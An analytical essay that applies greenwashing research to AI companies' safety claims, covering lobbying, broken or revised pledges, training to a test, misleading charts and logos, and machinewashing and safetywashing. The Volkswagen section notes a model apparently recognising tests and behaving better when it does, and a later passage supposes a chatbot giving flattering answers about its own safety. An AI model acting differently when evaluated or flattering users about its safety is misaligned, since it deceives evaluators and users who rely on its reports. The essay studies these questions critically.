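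Whether a claim counts as ad bluster depends on the question the company is answering. The institute praised Google DeepMind for its strong watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. Google could reasonably mention this in a discussion of fake images, but it would be changing the subject if it gave the same answer when asked how it would keep control of a very capable model. "It's the law, stupid!" is the company-level version of the sin of irrelevance. An example would be a large developer presenting a compulsory safety framework as voluntary.

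Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen studied a coal spill in Colombia to show how to detect fuzzy reporting. In January 2013, a barge belonging to the mining company Drummond began to sink in bad weather, and workers scooped coal into the sea to keep it afloat. The public learned of this 17 days later, when a journalist published photographs. The environmental regulator put the loss at about 1,870 tons.

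The researchers looked for a single fact, the amount of coal, in everything the company published or told others about the accident over the next three years. They found nine statements. A press release in February 2013 implied 107 tons. Three days later, the acting chief executive told a newspaper that it was 300. Four days after that, he told another newspaper that the company did not know the amount, and told an industry conference that it was 150. In April, the company's legal representative testified under oath that it was 35 tons. The sustainability report published in 2015 gave a range of 300 to 500.

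The regulator received a much lower figure than a newspaper had received two months earlier. A company may honestly revise an estimate as it learns more, but better measurement would not easily explain this difference. Readers could not have found the discrepancy from the sustainability report alone, so the method depends on comparing documents written for different audiences.

The same method works for AI safety claims. Google's statements about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed over several months in 2025, but each version added information and did not contradict the previous one. Google's reporting was slow and incomplete, whereas Drummond's was inconsistent, since at most one of its figures could be right.

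### Public support for regulation and private lobbying

Political spin is the form closest to GE's campaign, and lobbying also features in later accounts of machinewashing. OpenAI is a good test because it has taken many public positions. When Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, he urged lawmakers to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. The index records what the company did afterwards, and in some cases at about the same time:

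- In 2023 it lobbied European Union officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. It argued that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses.
- In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside evaluations and incident reports.
- In 2025 it supported a federal law that would override state AI laws. Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.
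- In 2026 it endorsed SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any such group.

OpenAI says a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, so it prefers a single national framework. This explains how it could want federal licences and still oppose SB 1047, a state bill, but not why it lobbied in Europe, where the AI Act was meant to apply across the whole Union. That lobbying would be consistent with its support for licences if OpenAI wanted them only for models more powerful than GPT-4.

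Altman's own statements are the hardest to reconcile, because a licence is a form of government approval. However, he made both in public to members of Congress, so anyone who followed the debate could see that his position had changed. People can change their minds for good reasons, and doing so is not deception. It would become deceptive if OpenAI kept citing the 2023 testimony as evidence of its current views. There is clearer evidence of inconsistency than of an attempt to mislead.

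The index is not entirely clear about OpenAI's position on California's SB 53. Its reviewers criticise the company for opposing the bill, but its summary of the company's positions lists "no public stance".

Google's case shows why a classifier should record who made a statement and who did the lobbying before concluding that the two conflict. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Trade associations that represent Google opposed both SB 53 and the Illinois bill. The reviewers saw a gap between Hassabis's message and Google's politics, but he heads one part of a much larger company, and the trade associations also represent other members.

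Anthropic's lobbying has been closer to its public position. It endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and announced a $20 million donation to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argues that some large companies use exaggerated fears about AI to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Under Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen's definition, political spin benefits the company at the expense of sustainability. To apply the term to Anthropic, a critic would have to show that the laws it supported made AI less safe, not merely that they suited Anthropic.

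### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisation scholars use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what a company professes and what it does or achieves. In policy-practice decoupling, the company doesn't follow its stated policy. In means-ends decoupling, the company follows the policy, but the practice does little to achieve its intended goal.

The index contains an example of policy-practice decoupling. Meta's whistleblower protection policy received reasonable scores for quality, but the reviewers thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

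Feix, Gruban and De Fauconberg used this distinction to divide greenwashing into two types in *Type I and II Greenwashing* (2024), and developed the typology further in a 2026 article. Type I exaggerates what a company does, while Type II exaggerates how much its actions contribute to sustainability. An airline that overstates how much plant-based fuel it uses commits Type I. If it reports the amount accurately but suggests that such fuel can make aviation sustainable, it commits Type II, because producing enough for all aircraft would take enormous areas of land.

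They describe three ways in which language can create this impression, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- **Means-ends conflation** puts the goal into the name of the action. It is awkward to ask whether "sustainable aviation fuel" is sustainable. It is similarly awkward to ask whether a "safety framework" makes anyone safer.
- **Ends blurring** leaves the goal so unclear that nobody can measure progress towards it. Companies describe sustainability as a "journey" without saying where it ends, and OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity is about as hard to measure.
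- **Causal misrepresentation** suggests that an action will bring about the goal when the connection is weak. A developer would do this if it implied that being able to inspect a model's inner workings was enough to keep it under control. One of the institute's reviewers objected to relying on such research because "detection is not prevention".

A developer could reply that people have to detect a problem before they can prevent the harm. That is a fair defence of the research, but not of a claim that the research is sufficient.

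Type II is harder to establish for AI than for aviation. Researchers can estimate how much land an airline's fuel would need, but nobody yet knows which measures would keep a far more capable AI system under control. A critic can seldom show that a measure will fail, but can show that a company has expressed more confidence in it than the evidence supports.

Feix and colleagues think that Type II is often unintentional, because employees repeat their industry's usual phrases without noticing what the phrases imply. Their work is conceptual and relies on selected examples, so it does not show how often this happens. But the explanation fits AI well, since regulators, journalists and critics also write "safety framework", and few of them mean to vouch for the document.

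### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

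If that report is accurate, OpenAI's practice did not match its stated policy. The pledge covered four years, however, and OpenAI might have supplied most of the computing power later. OpenAI also said that it would continue the work in other research teams, whose use of computing power might count towards the total. A company that defends itself on either ground should publish the figures, since outsiders cannot add them up.

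OpenAI also promised less than many readers probably assumed. The pledge covered 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured in July 2023, so the amount would stay fixed as the company grew. If total capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows that OpenAI could have kept the pledge exactly while using only a small share of its later capacity on the problem.

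Means-ends decoupling is a separate matter. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems within four years, and no amount of computing power could guarantee that. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that it might not succeed, so it did not clearly overstate what the computing power would achieve, even if OpenAI failed to provide it.

### Broken promises and revised ones

Anthropic's case is different because it changed its policy in public. According to the index, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned its 2023 promise to pause into an industry-wide recommendation that the company does not commit to following alone.

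A company breaks a promise if the promise is still in force when it comes due and the company doesn't keep it. It revises a promise openly if, before then, it announces the change and stops taking credit for the old version. By this test, the new policy is a revision unless Anthropic had already reached a point where the old one required a pause. The old policy's thresholds were ambiguous, as Anthropic admitted, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it had.

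Openly revising a promise is more honest than breaking it, but the revision can still harm people who relied on the original. An employee may have joined the company, or a legislator may have decided that a law was unnecessary, because of the promise to pause. The reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost". One of them judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause.

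A promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes burdensome gives little assurance, even if the company withdraws it openly. The original promise need not have been a lie, since Anthropic may have meant it in 2023 and later concluded that it could not keep it on its own. Developers should state in the promise itself who can change it, on what grounds and with how much notice, so that readers can decide how far to rely on it.

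Revising a policy also affects the two kinds of decoupling differently. If a company removes a promise it was not going to keep, its policy matches its practice again, but the weaker policy may do less to prevent a catastrophe, which is its intended purpose. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed its own rules would record an improvement.

Some newer statements are so conditional that a company could hardly break them. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to the index, a pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop together under terms that each could verify. Neither company promised to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause. Their statements describe what they would support and should not be counted as commitments.

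### Changing the product to pass the test

In all the cases so far, someone could in principle expose the problem by comparing a claim with good evidence. That method fails when a company manipulates the evidence, as Volkswagen admitted doing in September 2015. It had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, so the cars emitted far more on the road than in the tests.

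Siano, Vollero, Conte and Amabile (2017) studied the scandal using Volkswagen's social responsibility reports from 2012 to 2014, 1,151 headlines from American newspapers and interviews with former managers. They concluded that existing classifications of greenwashing did not cover it, and added a new type, "deceptive manipulation". The company had altered the product to produce false evidence. The cars would have appeared to meet TerraChoice's test for proof, because the laboratory really had measured low emissions.

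Tuning an AI model to a safety test can have a similar effect. A developer might train a model on the questions in a published test, or on many similar ones, until it refused them all. The score would rise even if the model still answered dangerous requests phrased differently. As Anthropic's experience with blackmail scenarios shows, this can happen even when the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

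But Volkswagen did more than tune an engine for the official test. Its software detected the test and switched to different behaviour. An engine designed to perform especially well at the speeds used in the test is still the same engine on the road. Similarly, training on safety questions may make a model safer in general, which is usually why developers do it. Such training becomes deceptive manipulation when a developer knows that the improvement is confined to the test and presents the score as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

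Testing a special version of a model is not necessarily deceptive either. The leading developers test versions trained to help with any request, to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. This makes the test harder to pass. But a developer would be doing much the same as Volkswagen if it gave outside testers a more cautious version than the one it released and didn't tell them.

Unlike a car, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes appeared to do. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result resembles Volkswagen's case, except that no engineer programmed the change in behaviour. The developer has not manipulated anything and may be as misled by the score as everyone else. Its responsibility begins when it notices the problem. If it then publishes the score without a warning, the claim is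 at least misleading.

In both cases, outsiders need a test the product can't detect. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Evaluators can compare a model's score on a published test with its score on new questions that the developer has never seen. A large gap would show that the published score is unreliable, but not whether anyone had caused the gap deliberately.

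### Whether the distinction holds for AI

LG's refrigerators used the same amount of electricity whatever LG did after selling them. But most people use a frontier model as a service on computers the developer controls, and the developer can change the model's instructions, adjust its filters, look for misuse and close accounts. The truth of a claim about the model can therefore depend on what the firm does. For example, a claim that a model does not help people build weapons could be true in March and false in June because the company dismissed the team that monitored misuse.

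A company's security also affects the safety of its product. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the company's filters or monitoring. The institute could not grade how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this. A buyer therefore cannot tell from an excellent refusal rate how long the safeguards behind it will last.

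Some risks also arise before a company has a product to make claims about. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A system card published on the day of release could describe the product accurately and still leave out the weeks when staff were using a model that outsiders had not finished testing.

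A company's promises about its own conduct can also depend on how customers use its product. Anthropic sets limits on the military use of its models. In June 2026, journalists asked Amodei about an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how Claude had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can state its limits accurately, but it cannot assure anyone that customers respect them unless it knows what those customers are doing.

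The institute's grades also mix the two levels. Its domain for current harms combines models' results on safety tests with companies' policies on privacy and military use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A company with a good grade can release a bad model, so a customer choosing between two models needs test results for both.

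The distinction therefore still helps in deciding where to look for evidence, but many AI safety claims need both labels. For a claim that a model refuses certain requests, the evidence is a test of a named version on a given date. A claim that a service is safe to use also requires evidence of how the company monitors it and how quickly it fixes problems. A claim that the company puts safety first requires a record of its decisions, especially the expensive ones.

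Models with openly published weights are closer to refrigerators, because once a customer has downloaded a copy, the developer's later conduct cannot make that copy safer or more dangerous. Mistral, which objected to its failing grade, told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. But customers can also retrain a model, which may remove its safeguards, so a test of the original file shows only how the model behaved when Mistral released it.

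## Misleading by statement and misleading by presentation

An advertisement can show a car in front of a forest, with birds singing in the background, and never mention the environment. Viewers may still conclude that the car pollutes less than others. Parguel, Benoit-Moreau and Russell call this executional greenwashing in *The Insidious Power of ‘Executional Greenwashing’*, and distinguish it from claim greenwashing, the focus of earlier research. Claim greenwashing misleads through a text's content or omissions. Executional greenwashing misleads through images, colours, sounds or format, and needs no false statement. It can happen whether or not the advertiser intends it.

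All of TerraChoice's sins except false labels are mainly forms of claim greenwashing.

### Four cells

A misleading statement or presentation can be about either a firm or a product, so there are four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cell | Environmental example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Product, by statement | "Biodegradable" on a detergent that does not break down | "Refuses all requests for help with weapons", about a model that answers some of them |
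| Product, by presentation | A photograph of a high-emission car in a forest | A chart that makes a small improvement look large |
| Firm, by statement | "We put nature first", from a company that lobbies against pollution limits | "Safety comes first", from a company that cuts its safety tests short to launch sooner |
| Firm, by presentation | Landscape photographs throughout a polluter's annual report | University logos on a developer's safety page, when the universities have done no safety work with it |

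Researchers have studied these cells very unevenly. A systematic review that sorted greenwashing into the four cells covered 67 publications from 2009 to 2018. Most of the research concerned claims about products, and only two articles dealt with executional greenwashing. The small number of studies doesn't show that executional greenwashing is rare in advertising. The reviewers searched only for "greenwashing" and closely related words, so they would have missed studies of nature imagery that used other terms.

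The line between statement and presentation is not completely firm either. Benoît-Moreau, Larceneux and Parguel (2010), in *L’oiseau rend-il la marque plus écolo*, treated the slogan "more ecological" as part of an advertisement's execution, along with a landscape and birdsong, whereas under the later scheme the slogan is a claim. They called the slogan "substantive" because it refers to a supposed quality of the product, and the landscape and birdsong "associative" because they only evoke nature.

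One way to settle many such cases is to imagine the document as plain text, with every factual assertion intact. If readers would still form the false belief, the document misleads by statement; otherwise, it misleads by presentation. A document can also do both, for example by printing a false statement about emissions over a photograph of a waterfall.

### Who is misled by a forest

Parguel, Benoit-Moreau and Russell based their predictions on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1981. In this theory, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely more on surface cues, such as pictures and sounds. A picture of a forest should therefore improve a car's image mainly among people who know little about cars and the environment. People who know more should look at the emissions.

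Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2014) ran three experiments with French consumers in *Can Evoking Nature in Advertising Mislead Consumers?* The first found that nature imagery raised a brand's ecological image, especially among people who knew little about environmental issues. The other two tested whether information about the product's actual environmental performance would correct that impression.

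European law already required car makers to give carbon dioxide emissions in their advertisements. Among non-experts, the figure alone did not correct the effect of the imagery. When the researchers added a traffic-light label, which placed the figure on a coloured scale like the one on household appliances, the effect disappeared among both experts and non-experts. This is probably because the colour shows whether a figure such as 155 grams per kilometre is high or low, which people can't judge from the number unless they know what other cars emit.

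An earlier study, *The power of 'executional greenwashing'. Evidence from the automotive sector*, had less encouraging results. In a representative sample of French consumers, nature imagery misled people whatever their level of environmental expertise. Labels showing environmental performance were meant to counteract the imagery but did not. They influenced only experts, and only in advertisements with a neutral setting. The studies may have used different labels or measured expertise differently, but together they give only moderate support to the idea that knowledge protects people.

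Another experiment suggests that a bare figure can even make matters worse. Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux (2012), in *Aux frontières de la publicité mensongère*, showed 198 people a website for a fictional car. The site prominently gave the car's emissions as 155 grams per kilometre, well above the European Commission's target average of 130. Some people saw a plain page, some saw a landscape, and some saw the landscape and heard birdsong.

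Experts ignored the landscape and the birds, and those who remembered the emissions figure thought less of the brand. Each added nature cue improved the car's image among non-experts, but only among those who remembered the figure. The researchers suggest that non-experts took the figure's publication as a sign that the manufacturer was confident about the car, in which case disclosing it made the imagery more persuasive.

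This result is fragile, however. About 125 people, or 63 per cent of the sample, were non-experts. They were split across three versions of the page and by whether they remembered the figure, so each group had only about 21 people on average. The researchers also could not randomly assign who remembered the figure. People who did may have looked more carefully at the whole page, including the landscape.

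The 2010 study by Benoît-Moreau and colleagues seems to show the opposite. It used a similar website, and the slogan "more ecological" improved the brand's image. The landscape and birdsong also helped the brand by making the site more pleasant, but they lowered its ecological image once the researchers held pleasantness constant. The researchers concluded that consumers were not generally fooled. But real visitors also experience the page's pleasantness, so the combined effect matters more than the effect with pleasantness held constant.

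Fella and Bausa (2024), in *Green or greenwashed*, describe research suggesting that people respond to words more rationally and to pictures more emotionally. In one experiment, 486 Americans saw advertisements for water in a plastic bottle. Some versions called it the most environmentally responsible consumer product in the world, and some of these also showed a picture of a lake among mountains and forests. The false claim made people suspect greenwashing. The picture gave them pleasant feelings of being in nature, which improved their opinion of the advertisement more than their suspicion lowered it. Knowing more about the environment helped people see through the false claim when it appeared alone, but did not measurably weaken the feelings the picture produced.

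That experiment measured how much people liked the advertisement and the brand, not whether they thought the product was green. A picture that only makes an advertisement more enjoyable isn't misleading. The French experiments are more relevant to greenwashing because they measured beliefs about the brand's effect on the environment, although they are nearly all about cars. Research by the British advertising regulator found a similar effect for food and drink. Marketing Beat (2024) reports that green colours and pictures of fresh produce, as well as words such as "natural", led people to think products were eco-friendly even when the advertisements did not explicitly say so.

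### Whether warnings help

If presentation can mislead people, warning them about it might protect them. *Two interventions for mitigating the harms of greenwashing on consumer perceptions* (Dutta-Powell, Rhee and Wodak, 2023) reports a test of this idea by the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy. The researchers showed 2,352 Australians three advertisements by fictional energy companies. One promoted the company's use of green energy in its offices, one invited readers to calculate their own carbon footprint, and one was about creating jobs. The researchers counted the first two as greenwashing, because they distracted readers from the company's main business or shifted responsibility to individuals.

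Roughly a third of the participants saw the advertisements without a warning. A second group first read a description of the two tactics, with examples. The third group first did a "prebunking" exercise, in which they chose the advertisement that would best serve a company trying to greenwash and then read why it was misleading. Everyone rated the companies and the advertisements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

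| Average rating of the two greenwashed advertisements | No warning | Description of tactics | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is environmentally friendly | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| The advertisement is a reliable guide to its practices | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.04 |

Both warnings worked about equally well, but people still rated the companies slightly above neutral. The warnings also lowered the green rating of the company that advertised only jobs, though by less, so people had become more suspicious of green advertising in particular but also of companies in general. The experiment included no honest green advertisement, and the researchers acknowledge that the warnings might have damaged trust in one just as much. They tested people immediately after the warning, when it was still fresh.

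The experiment by Dutta-Powell and colleagues is better evidence about warnings than about imagery. They attribute part of the greenwashing effect to imagery alone, since the carbon calculator advertisement made no specific claim about the company's practices. But the advertisement also contained text about carbon footprints, and no participants saw that text without the imagery, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

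Fella and Bausa did include an honest green product. In two studies with 700 people in Germany, they compared it with a greenwashed product and an ordinary one. Both the honest and the greenwashed products had green colours and pictures of nature. The honest product also had specific, true claims and official eco-labels, while the greenwashed one had vague, false or irrelevant claims and invented labels. People who were asked only whether they would buy the products were misled by the greenwashing. When the researchers asked how misleading the products seemed, people could distinguish the greenwashed product from the honest one.

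This result is more encouraging than a general rise in suspicion would be, because the question also helped people judge the honest product fairly. The question may have worked by making them read the claims and labels instead of relying on the colours. But shoppers are seldom asked whether a package is misleading, and the false claims in the study were easier to recognise than narrow or incomplete ones would be.

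The Australian experiment also found that greenwashing had the largest effect on the people most concerned about the environment. If the same is true of AI, people who worry about its dangers but cannot judge the technical evidence may be especially receptive to a document that looks responsible.

### The AI counterpart of a forest photograph

A forest photograph improves people's opinion of a car's emissions without containing any information about them. An AI counterpart would have to do the same for safety. Several features of developers' publications and products could have this effect, though some also carry useful information.

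A safety report may mislead by looking like a scientific paper. An abstract, numbered sections and references make it resemble work that independent scientists have reviewed before publication, even if only the company's own staff have checked it. A customer who will never read the 303 pages of the Claude Mythos Preview card might also take its length as a sign of care. But specialists need the description of a test to judge its result, so the format is comparable to the forest photograph only for readers who notice it and ignore the content.

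A chart can also mislead by presentation when its figures are correct. Suppose one model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests and its successor refuses 98 per cent. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 96 per cent, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, which seems to exaggerate a difference of one percentage point. Starting the axis at zero, however, could make a real improvement almost invisible, because the share of dangerous requests that the model answers has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2 per cent. A chart of answered requests, with an axis starting at zero, would avoid both problems.

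Partner logos contain less information. A logo on a safety page might belong to an organisation that tested the model, gave advice, bought the product or joined the same industry group. Readers may assume the most favourable of these, just as they may read too much into a certificate or a government test. An earlier French study, summarised by Benoît-Moreau and colleagues, gives some reason to expect this. Among non-experts, an ecological label that the company had awarded itself improved the brand's image, while green colouring and the word "sustainable" did not.

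Interactive web pages could also mislead by presentation. In *Perceived Greenwashing*, Szabo and Webster (2020) expected people to suspect less greenwashing on websites that felt more interactive, for instance those with panels that visitors could expand to read more. Their experiment with university students found that interactivity and suspicion were related. On an AI developer's website, expandable panels could make evidence easier to find, but they could also give an impression of openness when they contain little evidence.

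The closest counterpart to birdsong in an advertisement is probably the model's tone. A chatbot can reply calmly and politely, mention possible risks and recommend a doctor. A user might conclude that the model is careful in general, but its tone is no evidence that it will protect private files or refuse a dangerous request phrased differently. The tone creates an atmosphere, as birdsong does, but it is also part of the product, so users meet it every time they use the model. The developer may have trained the model to be courteous for ordinary reasons, without thinking about the impression this gives of its safety.

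Expertise may also protect readers less in AI than in the car market. A system card can cover biology, computer security and the model's own behaviour, and few people know all three well. A security specialist may scrutinise the chapter on cyberattacks but judge the chapter on biological weapons by its charts and references.

### When a cue is misleading

One objection is that every document has to be presented somehow. A developer must choose a typeface, a layout and an order for its results, and even plain text may inspire trust by looking sober. If any favourable effect on readers counted as executional greenwashing, a developer could avoid it only by making its documents unappealing.

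That would be a mistake, because the traffic-light label used colour and format, the same means as executional greenwashing, to give people a more accurate idea of a car's emissions. A cue should therefore count as misleading only if it leads a substantial share of the intended readers to a belief about safety that they would not have formed from the same content presented differently, and the available evidence does not support that belief.

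An advert that shows a high-emission car in front of a forest is misleading if it makes people think the car is clean. The same forest behind a car with very low emissions might produce the same belief, but the belief would be correct. Similarly, a testing organisation's logo is misleading if readers conclude that the organisation approved a model it only tested, but not if they correctly conclude that it tested the model.

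Neither condition mentions intent, since a designer may have added a logo only because the page looked empty.

The first condition requires a comparison between at least two realistic presentations, not with a perfectly neutral one, which may not exist. If only readers of one version believe that outsiders have checked the results, the presentation has caused the difference. Which group is right then depends on whether outsiders did check them. Without data from such a comparison, a classifier has to guess how readers will react, so an "executional" label on an AI document is usually less certain than a label based on its wording.

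A safety equivalent of the traffic-light label would have to meet the same conditions. Without an agreed measure like carbon dioxide per kilometre, someone would have to decide which test results to mark green or red. If each developer chose its own colours, the label could become another misleading cue.

### An experiment on safety documents

None of these experiments tested an AI developer's safety documents, and people may read a system card differently from a car advertisement. For a fairly simple direct test, researchers could write two short safety reports about invented models, one of which answers 2 of every 100 dangerous requests and the other 20. Each report would state that the company had run the tests itself.

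The researchers would then produce each report in two forms, one in plain text and the other with the layout of a scientific paper, charts that only repeat figures from the text, and logos of invented organisations with no stated role in the tests. They would give each reader one of the four versions at random and ask whether anyone outside the company had checked the results, how well the model would withstand a persistent attacker, and whether a school should use it.

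Using a good and a bad model matters because of the gap in the Australian study. The decorated reports might raise readers' confidence in both models equally. It would be more serious if they also made readers less able to tell the two models apart, because readers would then be relying on presentation instead of evidence. Warning some readers could also show whether a warning improves their judgement or only makes them distrust both models.

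The participants should include legislative staff, journalists and business customers, since they use such reports to make decisions. A short test of their knowledge beforehand would show whether expertise protects them from being misled. If the decorated version had an effect, a second experiment could test the layout, charts and logos separately. Using real system cards would make the experiment more realistic, but readers' existing opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic would then influence their answers.

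## Earlier attempts to apply greenwashing categories to AI

In 2022 the business ethicists Peter Seele and Mario Schultz published a model of "machinewashing", one of the most detailed attempts to apply the concept of greenwashing to AI. The model already included misleading images. Seele had also co-written the accusation-based definition of greenwashing. Seele and Schultz traced the word "machinewashing" to a 2018 publication by Wagner and to researchers from the MIT Media Lab, who used it in the Boston Globe in 2019.

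Other writers have since adapted the idea of greenwashing to AI, using the terms "safetywashing" and "AI washing". Some apply these terms to a company's conduct, and others to research projects, test results or product claims. "Safetywashing" has at least three senses, and only some of them involve misleading people.

### Machinewashing

Seele and Schultz reasoned by analogy from greenwashing, which is well studied, to the ethics of AI, a newer subject. They compared the two under five headings: what drives companies to mislead, what they hope to gain, what they do, examples, and the results. Then they looked for places where the comparison fails.

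Drawing analogies between greenwashing and machinewashing produces hypotheses that still need testing. For instance, uncertain regulation encourages greenwashing, so it may encourage machinewashing too. Seele and Schultz acknowledged that research on machinewashing was largely conceptual and suggested that others develop a scale to measure it.

"From Greenwashing to Machinewashing" (Seele and Schultz, 2022) defines machinewashing as a strategy of misleading communication or action about ethical AI, a topic that covers privacy, discrimination and job losses as well as safety. It also describes machinewashing as deliberate, so a developer that overstates the safety of its systems by mistake is not machinewashing.

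From regulators' guidance, TerraChoice's sins and other lists, they derived five ways to mislead.

| Way of misleading | What it covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Vague, inaccurate, meaningless or exaggerated claims | IBM's statement that its Watson system was helping doctors "outthink cancer" |
| Visuals | Images, demonstrations, seals and certificates | Sophia, a show robot whose public appearances led to accusations of hype |
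| Omission | Withholding or masking information, disclosing it selectively, or making incomplete comparisons | Using intellectual property claims to keep code away from outside assessors |
| Symbolic action | Initiatives that do not match what the company does | Ethics boards and in-house philosophers that achieve nothing meaningful |
| Covert lobbying | Open or hidden efforts to obtain favourable rules | Paying for academic institutes that study AI ethics |

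The first three rows concern what a company communicates, and the last two concern what it does. Omission, the broadest category, includes presenting a legal requirement as a voluntary achievement, which TerraChoice would treat as irrelevance, and disclosing only favourable facts, which resembles the hidden trade-off. Classifiers who use this scheme have fewer category boundaries to dispute, but each label is less informative.

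Seele and Schultz present lobbying as a way machinewashing goes beyond greenwashing. This is unconvincing because their own list of greenwashing practices includes lobbying. General Electric's campaign and the category of "political spin" also show that critics of greenwashing were already looking at lobbying. Funding research is weaker evidence than the other examples, since a company can pay for an institute without influencing its conclusions.

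Their idea that the AI itself can mislead is more likely to be new. They mention systems that imitate humans, present biased information or acquire a new use through an unannounced software update. A chatbot could also give a flattering answer when a customer asks how safe it is. Unlike the text on a product's packaging, that answer would not have been written by an employee and could differ from one customer to the next.

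### Which differences still hold

Seele and Schultz warned against applying every idea from greenwashing to AI, and listed several ways AI differs. One was that AI had few watchdogs. This is much less true in 2026, when METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute scrutinise developers, and the UK AI Security Institute tests their models. But outside testers still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Regulation has also become less uncertain for the largest companies, at least in California, which now requires them to have safety frameworks.

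Opacity still distinguishes AI claims from environmental ones. Seele and Schultz discussed asking companies to share the code of their algorithms, but a frontier model's code would reveal little, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Even someone who had the weights could not tell by inspecting them whether the model would help with an attack. Developers now publish far more about their tests than they did in 2022, so readers have more evidence about what a model does, but still little about why it does it.

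Claims about software are also still hard to check when the software changes after release. Seele and Schultz emphasised systems that adapt in real time. Frontier models, however, change largely through updates that developers choose to make, so a developer can at least attach a version and a date to a claim.

They also thought AI's harms were less visible than environmental ones, and contrasted an oil spill with a leak of private data. An AI system can contribute to very visible harm, but its part in that harm may be hard to see. For example, Amodei did not know how Claude had been used in the air strike that journalists asked him about. The remaining difference is in how hard it is to trace a harm to its cause, and this is often hard for pollution too.

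Later researchers have used the concept of machinewashing mainly to criticize companies. Wilfley and colleagues cite Seele and Schultz, among others, in their account of ethics-washing. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) study companies' language about safety as an expression of power, and warn researchers against lending legitimacy to it. They raise the question of who gets to define safety, which a list of misleading claims does not address.

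### Safetywashing on the forums

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI developed a similar term on their own forums. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" to describe people misleadingly portraying themselves or their projects as better for AI alignment than they are.

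The idea applies to researchers and start-ups as well as large companies. Scholl expected more of this as the field attracted more money and attention. Scholl gave the example of a company that planned to train AI models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", partly because the work would collect feedback about what people want.

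The slogan is vague about what the path is safer than. It may also be what Feix and colleagues call causal misrepresentation, if collecting feedback does little to keep a powerful system under control. Scholl had not spoken to anyone at the company and only guessed that the project would do more harm than good. The post therefore gives a reason to question the slogan but does not show that it was misleading.

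Scholl did not always require an intent to deceive. Scholl wrote that the most typical examples of greenwashing involve deception, but that some hotels' towel signs come from people who sincerely care, and the signs' net effect on the environment is probably slightly good. Scholl also did not know that others had already used the word. A commenter on the post recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

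Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, wrote a similar post before noticing Scholl's. It defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. Vaintrob lists four tactics that a company might use:

- It can choose an approach to safety that is convenient for it.
- It can use the word "safety" for other qualities that the public wants, such as a lack of bias.
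- It can promote its safety team in the media without giving the team much power.
- It can spread the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy.

The safety-team tactic is the easiest to match to a greenwashing category because it is a form of decoupling. The others are harder to classify. A company may choose a convenient approach because it works, and a company that dismisses concerns about AI is not necessarily presenting itself as careful. Dismissal is closer to an oil company's denial of climate change than to its butterfly preserve.

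Vaintrob also worried that, because of safetywashing, people who want to help might join or fund a company without realising that its work makes the danger worse. The company would also have less reason to improve, because it would already have the public's approval. Vaintrob suggested more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for preventing human extinction, and outside standards for evaluating projects.

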